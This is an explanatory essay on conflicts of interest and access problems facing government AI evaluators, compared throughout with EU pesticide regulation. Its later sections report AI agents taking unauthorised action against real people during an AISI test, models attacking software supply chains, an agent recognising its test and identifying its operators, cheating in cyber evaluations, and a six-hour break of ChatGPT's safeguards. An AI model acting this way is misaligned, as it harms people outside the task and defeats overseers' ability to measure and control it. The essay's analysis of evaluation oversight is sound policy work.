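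The labs' reasons for hiring also differ from the banks'. A lab wants people who can find flaws in its models, so a tester can impress it by finding serious ones, even if she reports them only in private. A lab has much less reason to admire her for insisting that the evaluator include a flaw in its published summary or call it serious. The hope of a job could therefore make the testing better but the public reporting less critical.

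### From the labs to government and back

At AISI, the people with lab experience are mostly in the technical leadership, which includes Jade Leung, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in 2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and the advisory board includes the academic Yoshua Bengio, according to the AI Security Institute.

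Other staff have never worked at a lab. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff from intelligence agencies, universities and companies. This mix gives some protection against a shared outlook, but the protection is modest if most of the people who decide what to test trained in the same places.

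AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and Davies's team broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Former lab employees have evidently not stopped the institute from finding problems in the labs' products. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so it is unclear whether they describe those problems as bluntly as an outsider would.

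Some staff at government evaluators call their time there a "tour of duty", and many turned down far higher pay to take the job. But staff who see the job this way expect to leave eventually, and the labs are the employers best placed to use what they learned.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), left government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI. She was director when the institute signed its access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) dates to August 2024.

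Nothing public suggests that Kelly favoured Anthropic, and the institute made the same kind of agreement with the company's main rival. She left at a change of administration, when directors often go. Her case differs from Farkas's because Anthropic did not hire her to lobby the institute she had run. But outsiders cannot check when talks about a job began or what an agency did about them. Public records of recusals would protect the evaluator and also protect people in her position from suspicion.

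### The rules in three capitals

US federal employees, including CAISI's, face the strictest legal limits while they are still in government. A criminal statute bars them from working on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. A CAISI tester must therefore stay out of a lab's evaluation from the first serious conversation about a job there. Ethics rules also generally keep new employees off matters involving anyone they worked for in the past year, unless an ethics official gives permission.

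The law is looser about what government employees do after they leave. They may never represent others before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior employees may not lobby their old agency for a year. But they can join a lab the next day and advise it behind the scenes, which O'Reilly thought no regulator could police.

In Britain, AISI's staff work for a government department and are subject to general civil service rules. They must declare relevant interests to their managers. Senior civil servants need approval for new jobs for two years after leaving, and the government can make them wait or forbid them to lobby. Only some junior staff need approval, and only for one year. These rules are not statutory, so a department can do little about someone who ignores them after leaving.

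A 25-year-old who leads attacks on a lab's safeguards may know more about its weaknesses than a senior official does. Rules that depend on rank therefore suit a ministry, where senior people hold the sensitive information, better than a technical institute.

Articles 11, 11a and 16 cover the AI Office's staff, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* (2018) sets out the rules in more detail. Unlike the British rules, Article 16 applies to staff of every rank. The law is fairly complete, but the public sees only part of how the Commission applies it. The Commission publishes an annual report, most recently in November 2026, on the later jobs of its former senior officials, meaning directors and directors-general. Few if any of the office's AI safety specialists would appear in it.

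Even less information is published about current staff. AISI's public profile of its leaders lists their former employers, but not their shareholdings or the labs whose models each of them stays away from. The EU agencies publish more. EMA publishes its managers' declarations of interests and CVs on its website and releases other staff's declarations on request, while EFSA publishes the declarations of its heads of department and unit. A model evaluator could do the same for the people who sign off its reports without revealing anything about a lab's technology.

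### Shares that are hard to sell

Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the British government's effort, to avoid a conflict of interest. He told The New York Times that the choice was "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion.

A stake worth $100,000 at the start could have been worth $22.5 million by then if held throughout. The real figure would be lower because the company issued new shares along the way, so each old share represented a smaller part of the company. Even so, few conflict-of-interest rules have ever required a public servant to give up so much.

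Selling his stake was still the right remedy. A chair influences everything an institute does, so Hogarth could not have recused himself from work on Anthropic's models and otherwise done his job as usual. The sale also permanently ended his financial interest. He might still favour a company he once backed, but he no longer gains if it does well.

An engineer from a lab may not be able to follow his example. If she worked for Google, she has shares in its parent company, Alphabet, and can sell them on the stock market in minutes at a known price. But if she worked for a private company, she may need its consent to sell her shares, or have to wait until it arranges a sale for its staff, and between these sales nobody knows exactly what the shares are worth.

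Lab staff often hold options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an employee leaving a lab to join an evaluator has 20,000 options at $5 each. She must pay $100,000 to turn them into shares, and may owe tax on the gain before she can sell any. Companies often give departing staff only a few months to do this. If the evaluator tells her to give up her financial interest in the lab immediately, she may have to choose between losing most of her savings and turning down the job.

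Unvested equity is shares or options that an employee has not yet earned, usually because she has not stayed long enough. She normally loses it when she resigns, which ends the conflict of interest it creates. But if the lab makes an exception and lets her keep earning it while she works for the government, part of her income would depend on the lab's goodwill.

A tester who used to work at a lab can still depend on it financially, even if her equity has fully vested. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. A tester whose former lab had that power over her shares would have reason to worry about her savings whenever she wrote a harsh report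 about it.

Some of the usual remedies also work badly here. US rules exempt small holdings in listed companies from the criminal statute, but not holdings in private ones. A blind trust, in which a manager trades for the owner without telling her what he buys or sells, does not help if he cannot sell the shares and she knows the trust still holds them.

She could recuse herself instead, but her shares in lab A also give her a financial interest in its competitors doing badly, so she would have to recuse herself from evaluating every leading lab's models until she sold the shares. She could still build testing tools or study how well the tests work, although even there she might favour methods on which lab A's models do well.

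An evaluator could reduce the problem by dealing with a new employee's equity before she starts. It could ask candidates for the terms of their equity as well as the amount, since a lab's right to cancel or delay a sale matters as much as the value. It could then agree a deadline for selling, such as the lab's next staff sale, and restrict the employee's work until then. It could also refuse to let anyone keep earning equity from a lab. The labs could help by letting people who leave for public service sell early at the last agreed price. They would have to offer everyone the same terms, because deciding case by case would let a lab choose which of its future examiners to reward.

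## Judging products on data their makers supply

An evaluator whose staff hold no shares or consultancies can still reach the wrong answer if the company it assesses chooses the evidence. EFSA faces this problem in most of its work on products, because EU law makes applicants pay for the safety studies in their dossiers.

The European Union gives two reasons for judging products on their makers' data in the preamble to Regulation 2019/1381, its law on the transparency of food assessments. It considers the public safer if a company must prove that a product is safe before selling it than if authorities must prove that it is dangerous before banning it. It also thinks taxpayers should not fund expensive studies that help a company bring a product to market. These are good reasons for making the company pay for the studies, but weaker reasons for letting it run them, since an authority could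 commission the studies and bill the company.

### How authorities check a company's studies

Pesticide companies mostly follow prescribed test methods. International guidelines specify, for example, how to test for developmental neurotoxicity, which is harm to the developing brain. A laboratory gives groups of female rats different daily doses of a chemical, or none, during pregnancy and nursing. It then examines the offspring's brains and tests how much the young rats move, how they react to a sudden noise and how well they learn. The key result is the highest dose that did no harm, which regulators usually divide by 100 to set a limit for people.

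The laboratory must also follow good laboratory practice (GLP), a set of rules for planning, recording and archiving studies. Many countries made GLP compulsory about four decades ago, after fraud was discovered in American safety testing. National inspectors visit the laboratories, and EFSA has individual studies audited. EFSA selected 18 studies for audit in 2025, and three more audits followed on request. In one of the 17 audits completed that year, the national authority could not confirm that the study had followed GLP. The sample is small, since a single pesticide dossier can contain hundreds of studies.

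One member state, the rapporteur, then evaluates the pesticide dossier with help from a second country and writes an assessment report. EFSA invites comments from the public, the applicant and the other member states, and holds a meeting between its own experts and national ones. EFSA publishes its conclusions, and the Commission decides on approval with the support of a qualified majority of member states.

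These checks can catch a forged result or a careless reading of a study in the dossier, but they are much less useful for detecting studies that the company left out.

### Studies that never arrived

*What you don't know can still hurt you*, a 2022 paper by the Stockholm researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, reported that a study was missing from the dossier for renewing approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. One of the companies applying for the renewal had paid for the study in 2001. It tested a related salt's effects on brain development and found changes in how much young rats moved.

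Mie and Rudén (2023) then looked for other cases. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, they checked whether developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also appeared in the latest EU dossier for the same substance. Nine of the 35 studies (26 percent) were missing, all without explanation.

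| Pesticide | Who paid for the study | Effect on the EU's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta | Lower safety limits, which restrict some uses |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer | Contributed to the refusal to renew approval |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta | Contributed to a classification as a suspected reproductive hazard |
| Fenamidone | Bayer | Possible |
| Fluazinam | ISK | Possible |
| Glyphosate trimesium | Syngenta | Possible |
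| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical | Possible |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer | None |
| Buprofezin | Unknown | Unknown |

The researchers judged for themselves which effects were "possible", relying mostly on American reviews of the studies. Fluazinam, a fungicide that apple growers in northern Italy use heavily, is an example. The EU's limit on how much a person can safely eat in one day comes from a rabbit study in which 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did no harm. Dividing that dose by 100 gives the limit of 0.07 milligrams. In the missing study, young rats were unharmed only up to 2 milligrams, which would give a limit of 0.02. Authorities might decide that the rat study has little bearing on a single day's exposure, but they need the study to make that judgement.

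The count of nine needs some care. EU authorities had already seen a version of the ethoprophos study in 2005, although they missed the effects that American reviewers found at every dose. A different company, AMVAC, applied for renewal in 2016 and left the study out. In cases like this, the researchers could not tell whether the study's owner had failed to share it or the applicant had ignored it. They also could not detect studies that companies had kept from both the US and the EU, so the true number could be higher.

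### What the companies and EFSA replied

Bayer says in its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* that it gave the authorities the complete data package under the rules of the time, and that the missing studies added nothing that could affect the assessment. Terra Daily reported that Syngenta also said it had complied with all regulatory requirements. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, ISK said it had submitted the fluazinam study in 2020 and had not been required to do so earlier. Nissan Chemical said it had submitted the pyridaben study in February 2023, which was five months after the researchers told EFSA about it.

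The disagreement is partly about what the rules required. EU law did not generally oblige companies to test pesticides for developmental neurotoxicity, so a company could consider such a study an extra. But for three decades the law has required companies to give a "full and unbiased report" of the studies they have conducted, or an acceptable reason for leaving one out. The researchers' reading fits that wording better.

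Bayer's claim that the studies could not have affected the assessment holds for fenamiphos but is hard to defend for ethoprophos. EFSA eventually accepted the American finding, which contributed to the EU's 2019 decision not to renew approval, as did EFSA's concern that the chemical might damage DNA.

EFSA told the researchers that it had asked for the buprofezin study, already had the fluazinam study, and would inform the rapporteur about pyridaben. In July 2023 the European Parliament's programme for a public hearing, *How to make sure that pesticide manufacturers disclose results of toxicity studies* (2023), listed speakers from Bayer and Syngenta.

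None of this proves that the companies meant to deceive anyone. They had sent all nine studies to American regulators, which suggests they weren't trying to hide them. But selective submission can badly mislead regulators even when every study is honest. Suppose a chemical is harmful and each study has an even chance of missing the harm. A company that runs three studies has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one that finds no harm, and if it submits only that one, the chemical will look safe.

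The penalties for withholding pesticide studies in the EU give companies little reason to be thorough. Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which an EU country had prosecuted a company for it. They contrast this with medicines, where GlaxoSmithKline accepted a US criminal fine of about $243 million in 2012 for not submitting safety data on a diabetes drug.

### Choices in design and analysis

A company that submits every study can still influence the results by how it designs them. Earlier tests of fenamidone, a fungicide, had suggested effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, so the EPA asked for a developmental study in the same strain. Bayer submitted a study in a different strain. There may have been a practical reason, but that study could not answer the EPA's question.

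A company can also benefit from how its data are interpreted. For six of the nine missing studies, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the testing laboratory considered harmless with the one that authorities derived from the same data. The authorities' figure was lower in four cases. In the fifth, the doses were equal but the authorities identified a more serious effect, and in the sixth the two agreed. The laboratory's interpretation favoured the company in all five cases where they differed, though six cases are not many and regulators are supposed to be cautious.

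The sharpest dispute over analysis concerned chlorpyrifos, an insecticide. In *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) re-examined the raw data from a study that the producer had commissioned in the 1990s. They found changes in the size of one part of the brain at every dose, which the laboratory's summary had not reported. They also argued that the nursing pups had received too little of the chemical. To check that its tests worked, the laboratory had dosed some rats with lead, which is known to harm the brain. It found no effect on their behaviour, which suggests that the tests could also miss harm from another chemical.

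In *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”*, the producer and the laboratory replied that authorities in the United States, Australia, Canada and the EU had all reviewed and accepted the study, and that more than 4,000 studies and reports had examined the product. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, rejected parts of the reply as unjustified. Acceptance by several authorities is reassuring only if they reanalysed the data independently. If they relied on the same summary, they could all have missed the same problem. The EU ended its approval of chlorpyrifos in 2020, after EFSA raised concerns about DNA damage and harm to the developing brain.

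### The glyphosate text dispute

Germany was the rapporteur when glyphosate came up for renewal in the EU, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health evidence. The assessment was unusually contentious because the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while BfR and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) thought it unlikely to cause cancer.

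Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism researcher, compared BfR's sections on published studies with the corresponding part of the application, which Monsanto had submitted for a group of manufacturers. The campaign group WeMove Europe published his opinion. *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019), a longer analysis commissioned by members of the European Parliament, later classed about half the text in the chapters on published studies as plagiarism. The copied text included the applicants' explanation of how they had evaluated those studies, which BfR presented as its own approach.

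BfR denied doing anything improper. It insisted in *Glyphosate* (2017) that it had reviewed the original studies in detail and under its own responsibility. It also argued that a dossier is a compilation of existing studies rather than an original scientific work, and that assessors everywhere reuse relevant passages after checking them. It said this was also standard for medicines, biocides and other chemicals. In Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019), BfR responded to the 2019 analysis by pointing to the critical remarks it had added to the report and rejecting "all accusations of deliberate deception".

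BfR's defence of copying applicants' text is reasonable for descriptions but much weaker for judgements. If an applicant has accurately written that a study used 50 rats per group, an assessor gains nothing by rewording it. But when an applicant dismisses an independent study as unreliable and the assessor repeats the dismissal word for word, nobody else can tell whether the assessor reached that view independently or simply accepted it. Assessors could avoid this doubt by clearly marking which text came from the applicant.

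The copying probably did not determine whether glyphosate stayed approved. Four member states carried out the next assessment together, and the EU renewed the approval again in 2023, although that review also relied heavily on company studies.

### What Regulation 2019/1381 changed

In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to base approvals on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission refused the ban and left testing to the companies, but it proposed new controls on how they do it. These became Regulation 2019/1381, which amended the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the general food law that created EFSA. The new rules have applied since 27 March 2021:

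- **Notification.** A company must tell EFSA about each study it commissions for an application before the study starts, and so must the laboratory. If a notified study is missing from the dossier without a good reason, EFSA does not accept the application as valid. A company that then supplies the study has to wait six months before EFSA looks at the application again.
- **Publication.** EFSA publishes the dossier, apart from information it accepts as confidential.
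- **Consultation.** EFSA asks the public whether other relevant data exist. When a company wants to renew an approval, EFSA also consults on the studies it plans to run.
- **Verification.** The Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies at public expense to check the evidence. Parltrack, which follows EU legislation, notes that this is only for exceptional circumstances.

The laboratory's duty to notify matters because a company that wanted to hide a study would also need the laboratory to stay silent. The duty is weaker abroad, where it covers laboratories only if the EU has a suitable agreement with their country.

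The rules do not apply to studies that started before March 2021, which is a serious gap for pesticides. Mie and Rudén counted 318 approved active substances, excluding microorganisms and low-risk products, and found that the EU had first approved only four of them in the previous five years. Companies seldom repeat old studies for a renewal, so authorities will rely mostly on pre-2021 evidence for many years. Mie and Rudén suggest comparing EU dossiers with the EPA's and with the lists of studies that GLP inspectors can obtain from laboratories.

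### Results since 2021

Bernhard Url, then EFSA's executive director, called the regulation a "game changer" for transparency, according to EFSA's *14th stakeholder bureau report* (2024). He was judging his own agency, but Mie and Rudén's work provides some independent support. They could identify the nine missing studies because EFSA had published the dossiers online.

Publication takes a lot of work. EFSA made 518 decisions on confidentiality in 2025. Feed ingredient makers complained in FEFANA's *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025) that confidentiality checks and study notification had added to their paperwork and slowed assessments, especially for small firms. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025), food companies also wanted changes to the regulation and said long timelines led businesses to launch products outside the EU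 first. The public health association EUPHA agreed that the rules should be simpler but wanted to preserve openness.

EFSA's output gives the companies' complaint some support. It closed 610 scientific questions in 2025, while its baselines for 2017 to 2020 add up to 685 a year. But the regulation is only one possible cause. EFSA blames delays partly on poor dossiers, which force it to stop and ask for more information, and on a shortage of pesticide assessors.

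Verification studies seem to be rare, if they happen at all. EFSA's account of its work on regulated products in 2025 covers GLP audits and confidentiality decisions but mentions no verification studies. The Commission reserves its power to seek them for exceptional controversies, so companies have little reason to expect that anyone will repeat their routine tests, and the power is unlikely to change how they design those tests.

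### What an evaluator can test for itself

AI evaluators have an important advantage over EFSA's toxicologists because they can run the product themselves. Repeating a rat study takes many animals and a lot of money. If a lab reports that its model failed a hacking task, an evaluator with access can repeat the task, give the model more time or better tools, and see whether it still fails. AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview relied on tests of this kind. The EU equivalent would be to run a verification study on every product.

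Independent testing reduces a lab's influence over design and analysis, but some evidence exists only inside the lab:

- the data the lab trained the model on, which may have included the answers to the evaluator's tests;
- results from earlier versions, or from versions without safeguards;
- incidents during the lab's own use of the model;
- long trials that compare people working with and without the model, which an evaluator could repeat only at considerable cost.

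For all of these, the evaluator depends on the lab much as EFSA depends on an applicant. Unlike chemicals, some models also show signs of recognising tests, so the lab's records of ordinary use may reveal behaviour that the evaluator's experiments miss.

Labs also have more freedom than pesticide companies in how they test, because AI has no equivalent of the prescribed rat study. Suppose a lab measures how often its model can break into a simulated company network. It tries five set-ups with different tools and numbers of attempts, and the model succeeds 2, 3, 5, 12 and 30 percent of the time. The lab reports only the 3 percent result, which is accurate for that set-up but badly understates what the model can do. An evaluator that didn't know about the other set-ups might run its own test, get 12 percent and conclude that it had found the worst case.

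The glyphosate dispute also has a parallel in AI evaluation, where an evaluator short of time may take some findings from the safety report that the lab publishes with its model. This is reasonable if the evaluator states which results it reproduced and which it took on trust.

### Registering a lab's tests in advance

A notification rule for labs could work much like the one for pesticides. Before a test, the lab would record the model version, the risk being tested, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the result that would cause concern. Afterwards it would record the outcome or explain why it had stopped early. In the example above, the evaluator would see five entries and ask for all five results.

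The rule would first need a workable definition of a test. A rat study has a protocol and a starting date, but a lab may run automated tests on a model many times a day while training it. Registering every run would produce a list too long to use. The rule could instead cover only tests that support a safety claim or a decision to release the model, but then a lab could try a test informally and register it only if it liked the result. To prevent this, the lab would have to keep automatic logs of every run and let inspectors compare them with the register.

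Those logs would matter more for AI than they do for pesticides because AI labs do much of their testing in-house, so no outside laboratory would file a matching notification. Where a lab does hire outside testers, those testers could notify the evaluator separately.

The register would also need to be confidential at first, because it would describe unreleased models and tests for dangerous abilities. After a model's release, the evaluator could publish a summary that includes how many registered tests the lab had supplied no results for.

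Registration would be harder to enforce for AI models. EFSA can refuse to consider an incomplete application, which keeps the product off the market. AISI and CAISI don't receive applications, so they could only make registration a condition of their voluntary agreements with labs. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a lab that supplies incomplete or misleading ones, but it would still need to know that a test had taken place. Until labs have to register their tests, the office could at least ask a lab for a signed list of every test it has run on a model for a particular risk, so that leaving one out would be a false statement.

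A register would become useful sooner for AI than for pesticides, because labs replace their leading models so often that a register started now could cover most widely used models within about two years.

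## What model evaluators need from the labs they test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their leading models on computers they control, so AISI and CAISI can repeat a lab's tests only with that lab's permission. The lab then makes several decisions, including which version to supply and how to describe the findings in its own safety report, and each can change what the public learns.

Anyone can download and test "open-weight" models without permission, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator could therefore do useful work without the labs' cooperation, but it would learn about new hacking abilities several months late.

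### Agreeing to a test

AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Transformer reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

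Governments announce these agreements in broad terms, and the clauses that matter most for independence are seldom public. Outsiders generally cannot tell what an evaluator must keep confidential, whether the lab may comment on a draft, or whether the lab can withdraw access during an evaluation. The terms probably differ a good deal. A May 2026 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

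METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. OpenAI required this because it had shared sensitive information about the model. METR got more information than an outsider normally would, but in return the company it was assessing could block its report.

A lab can fairly ask to check an evaluator's draft report for trade secrets and factual errors. If the lab also had the right to approve the whole text, it could use that right to bargain over the conclusions. An agreement could give the lab a fixed number of days to mark secrets and errors, and leave all other decisions about the text to the evaluator.

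### Which version, and for how long

A lab keeps training a model until shortly before release, and sometimes afterwards, which produces many versions, called checkpoints. Test results can depend on which checkpoint an evaluator tests, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that the checkpoint AISI tested in April 2026 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

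With only ten attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if the two versions were equally able. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a real improvement is the more likely explanation.

A lab that wanted a mild report could supply an early checkpoint and release a later one. Another lab might do the same innocently, because the final version may not exist when testing has to start. The evaluator can protect itself by naming the version it tested in its report and repeating a few tests on the released model.

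The length of access matters because evaluators may need many attempts to find an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in an average of one in 20 attempts. An evaluator with time for five attempts has a 23 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one with time for 50 has a 92 percent chance.

Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and its performance was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A lab that offers only a few days of access, or caps how much the evaluator can run, may make its model look weaker than it is.

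### Safeguards on and off

Labs train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that block them. If such a model fails a hacking task, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether it was unable to do the task or refused. The difference matters to a government that wants to know what would happen if someone stole the model or got round its safeguards.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists what an evaluator needs, including a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the lab has not trained to refuse requests, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. The list also includes fine-tuning access, which lets the evaluator train the model further, and regular discussions with the lab staff who know the model best. Only the lab can provide these for a closed model.

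AISI had such access for its December 2026 report on two OpenAI models. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI warns that these results do not describe the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on. It also disclosed that the network had no defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

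If OpenAI had supplied only the public versions of its models, they might have refused the task, and AISI could have reported a reassuring but nearly useless score. However, providing fuller access also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. AISI says it expects to test other labs' models in future, but for now readers know that OpenAI's models can do this and do not know whether its competitors' can. A lab that cooperates may therefore get alarming headlines that a less helpful lab avoids.

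AISI's researchers still do not learn how the labs train their leading models, according to The New York Times, so they cannot check whether a model has already been trained on tasks like those in their tests.

### What the lab learns from the tests

When an evaluator sends its tasks to a model on the lab's computers, the lab may be able to read those tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators, like labs, have secrets to protect, especially "held-out" tests, which are useful only until the developer sees them.

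Suppose an evaluator tries 200 dangerous requests and the model answers 30. If the lab can read the requests, it can train the next version to refuse those 30. The evaluator's repeat test will then show a perfect score, even though the model may still answer the same questions in slightly different words. This could also happen by accident, since the requests could end up in the training data with the rest of the lab's logs.

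Labs have reasons to limit access. A stolen model could do serious damage, and a government office may be easier to break into than a lab. Evaluators can also lose control of a model. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

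AISI disclosed the incident and described changes to its security in October. But a lab could now cite the incident as a reason to refuse when AISI next asks for a model without safeguards. The objection would have some merit, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the lab was being careful or avoiding scrutiny.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better than usual or hide its abilities if it recognises that it is being tested, and an evaluator's precautions do not always prevent it from noticing. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agent worked out that it was at AISI, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

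An evaluator that sees only a model's final answers has little chance of noticing this. It could learn more from the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. Records of each step the model takes also help to catch cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator with limited access can therefore get a wrong result even when it is fully independent of the lab and the lab is honest.

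### From private report to system card

After testing, the evaluator usually reports its findings to the lab first. AISI's Xander Davies told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and report back. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the model against ways around its safeguards that testers had found in earlier periods.

This order makes sense, because publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But it also lets the lab shape how the public hears about the finding. The lab usually describes outside tests in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. If an evaluator finds four weaknesses and the lab fixes three, the lab might write that outside testers found several weaknesses and that it has addressed their findings. Readers would not learn that one was still unfixed unless the evaluator also published. The evaluator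 could do so safely by giving only how many weaknesses it found, how many it had retested and how many were still open.

AISI publishes under its own name. Its findings on Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. AISI shares the research it keeps private only with certain government agencies and companies.

OpenAI's recent system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer. These two documents are weak evidence of what CAISI found, because the sample is small and the labs wrote both. CAISI may have reported problems privately that the labs left out. It also has fewer resources than AISI, which has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff.

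The comparison was more even in late 2024, when the two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. AISI's list of publications for January to October 2026 includes only one joint model assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own model assessments, and the labs' cards have since been one of the few places where its work on American models could appear.

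### Why an evaluator might hold back

An evaluator with no legal powers needs access to a lab's next model more than the lab needs the evaluator's next report. Publishing a blunt account of a weakness benefits the public once, but it could endanger access to future models that would be useful for years. The evaluator's director might sincerely conclude that softer wording protects more people in the long run. The lab would not have to threaten anyone, and the decision would leave no evidence.

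Separating findings that labs dislike from those they can accept makes it easier to look for this effect. A high score on a hacking test is alarming, but it also shows that the model is capable, which is good publicity for the lab. AISI's report on Mythos Preview supported the reason Anthropic had given for not releasing the model to the public. Evidence that safeguards are weak, or that a model acts against instructions, is much less welcome to labs.

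AISI has published findings unwelcome to the labs it tests. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during AISI's July incident. Its December report covers GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the September finding evidently did not end OpenAI's cooperation. These cases suggest that labs do not always cut off an evaluator after a harsh report, but they do not show whether AISI softened or omitted other findings.

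The labs have good reasons to keep cooperating. They get expert testing that taxpayers pay for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs set up, says outside evaluators can help confirm that a lab's own test methods work. AISI argues that state evaluators can also draw on national security knowledge, which a lab could not simply buy from a private tester. Davies's account suggests that cooperation also makes the labs' products safer. He said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us."

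That reply is convincing for faults a lab can fix cheaply before release. Cooperation is more likely to break down when a fault has no quick fix and the evaluator would advise delaying a profitable model.

### The five-month wait for Mythos

The case of Claude Mythos shows how much European evaluators depend on a lab choosing to give them access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix weaknesses in their software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, had talks with Anthropic but no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

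The European Commission also failed to get access to Anthropic's Mythos at first. In May a spokesperson said it had been trying for weeks, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was meanwhile sharing a cyber model of its own with the AI Office. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

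At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join its early-access programme, people familiar with the decision told Bloomberg. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access, following a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). In September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version.

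The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this five-month wait with ENISA's access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If all its safeguards were on, ENISA may learn less than AISI would from a version without them.

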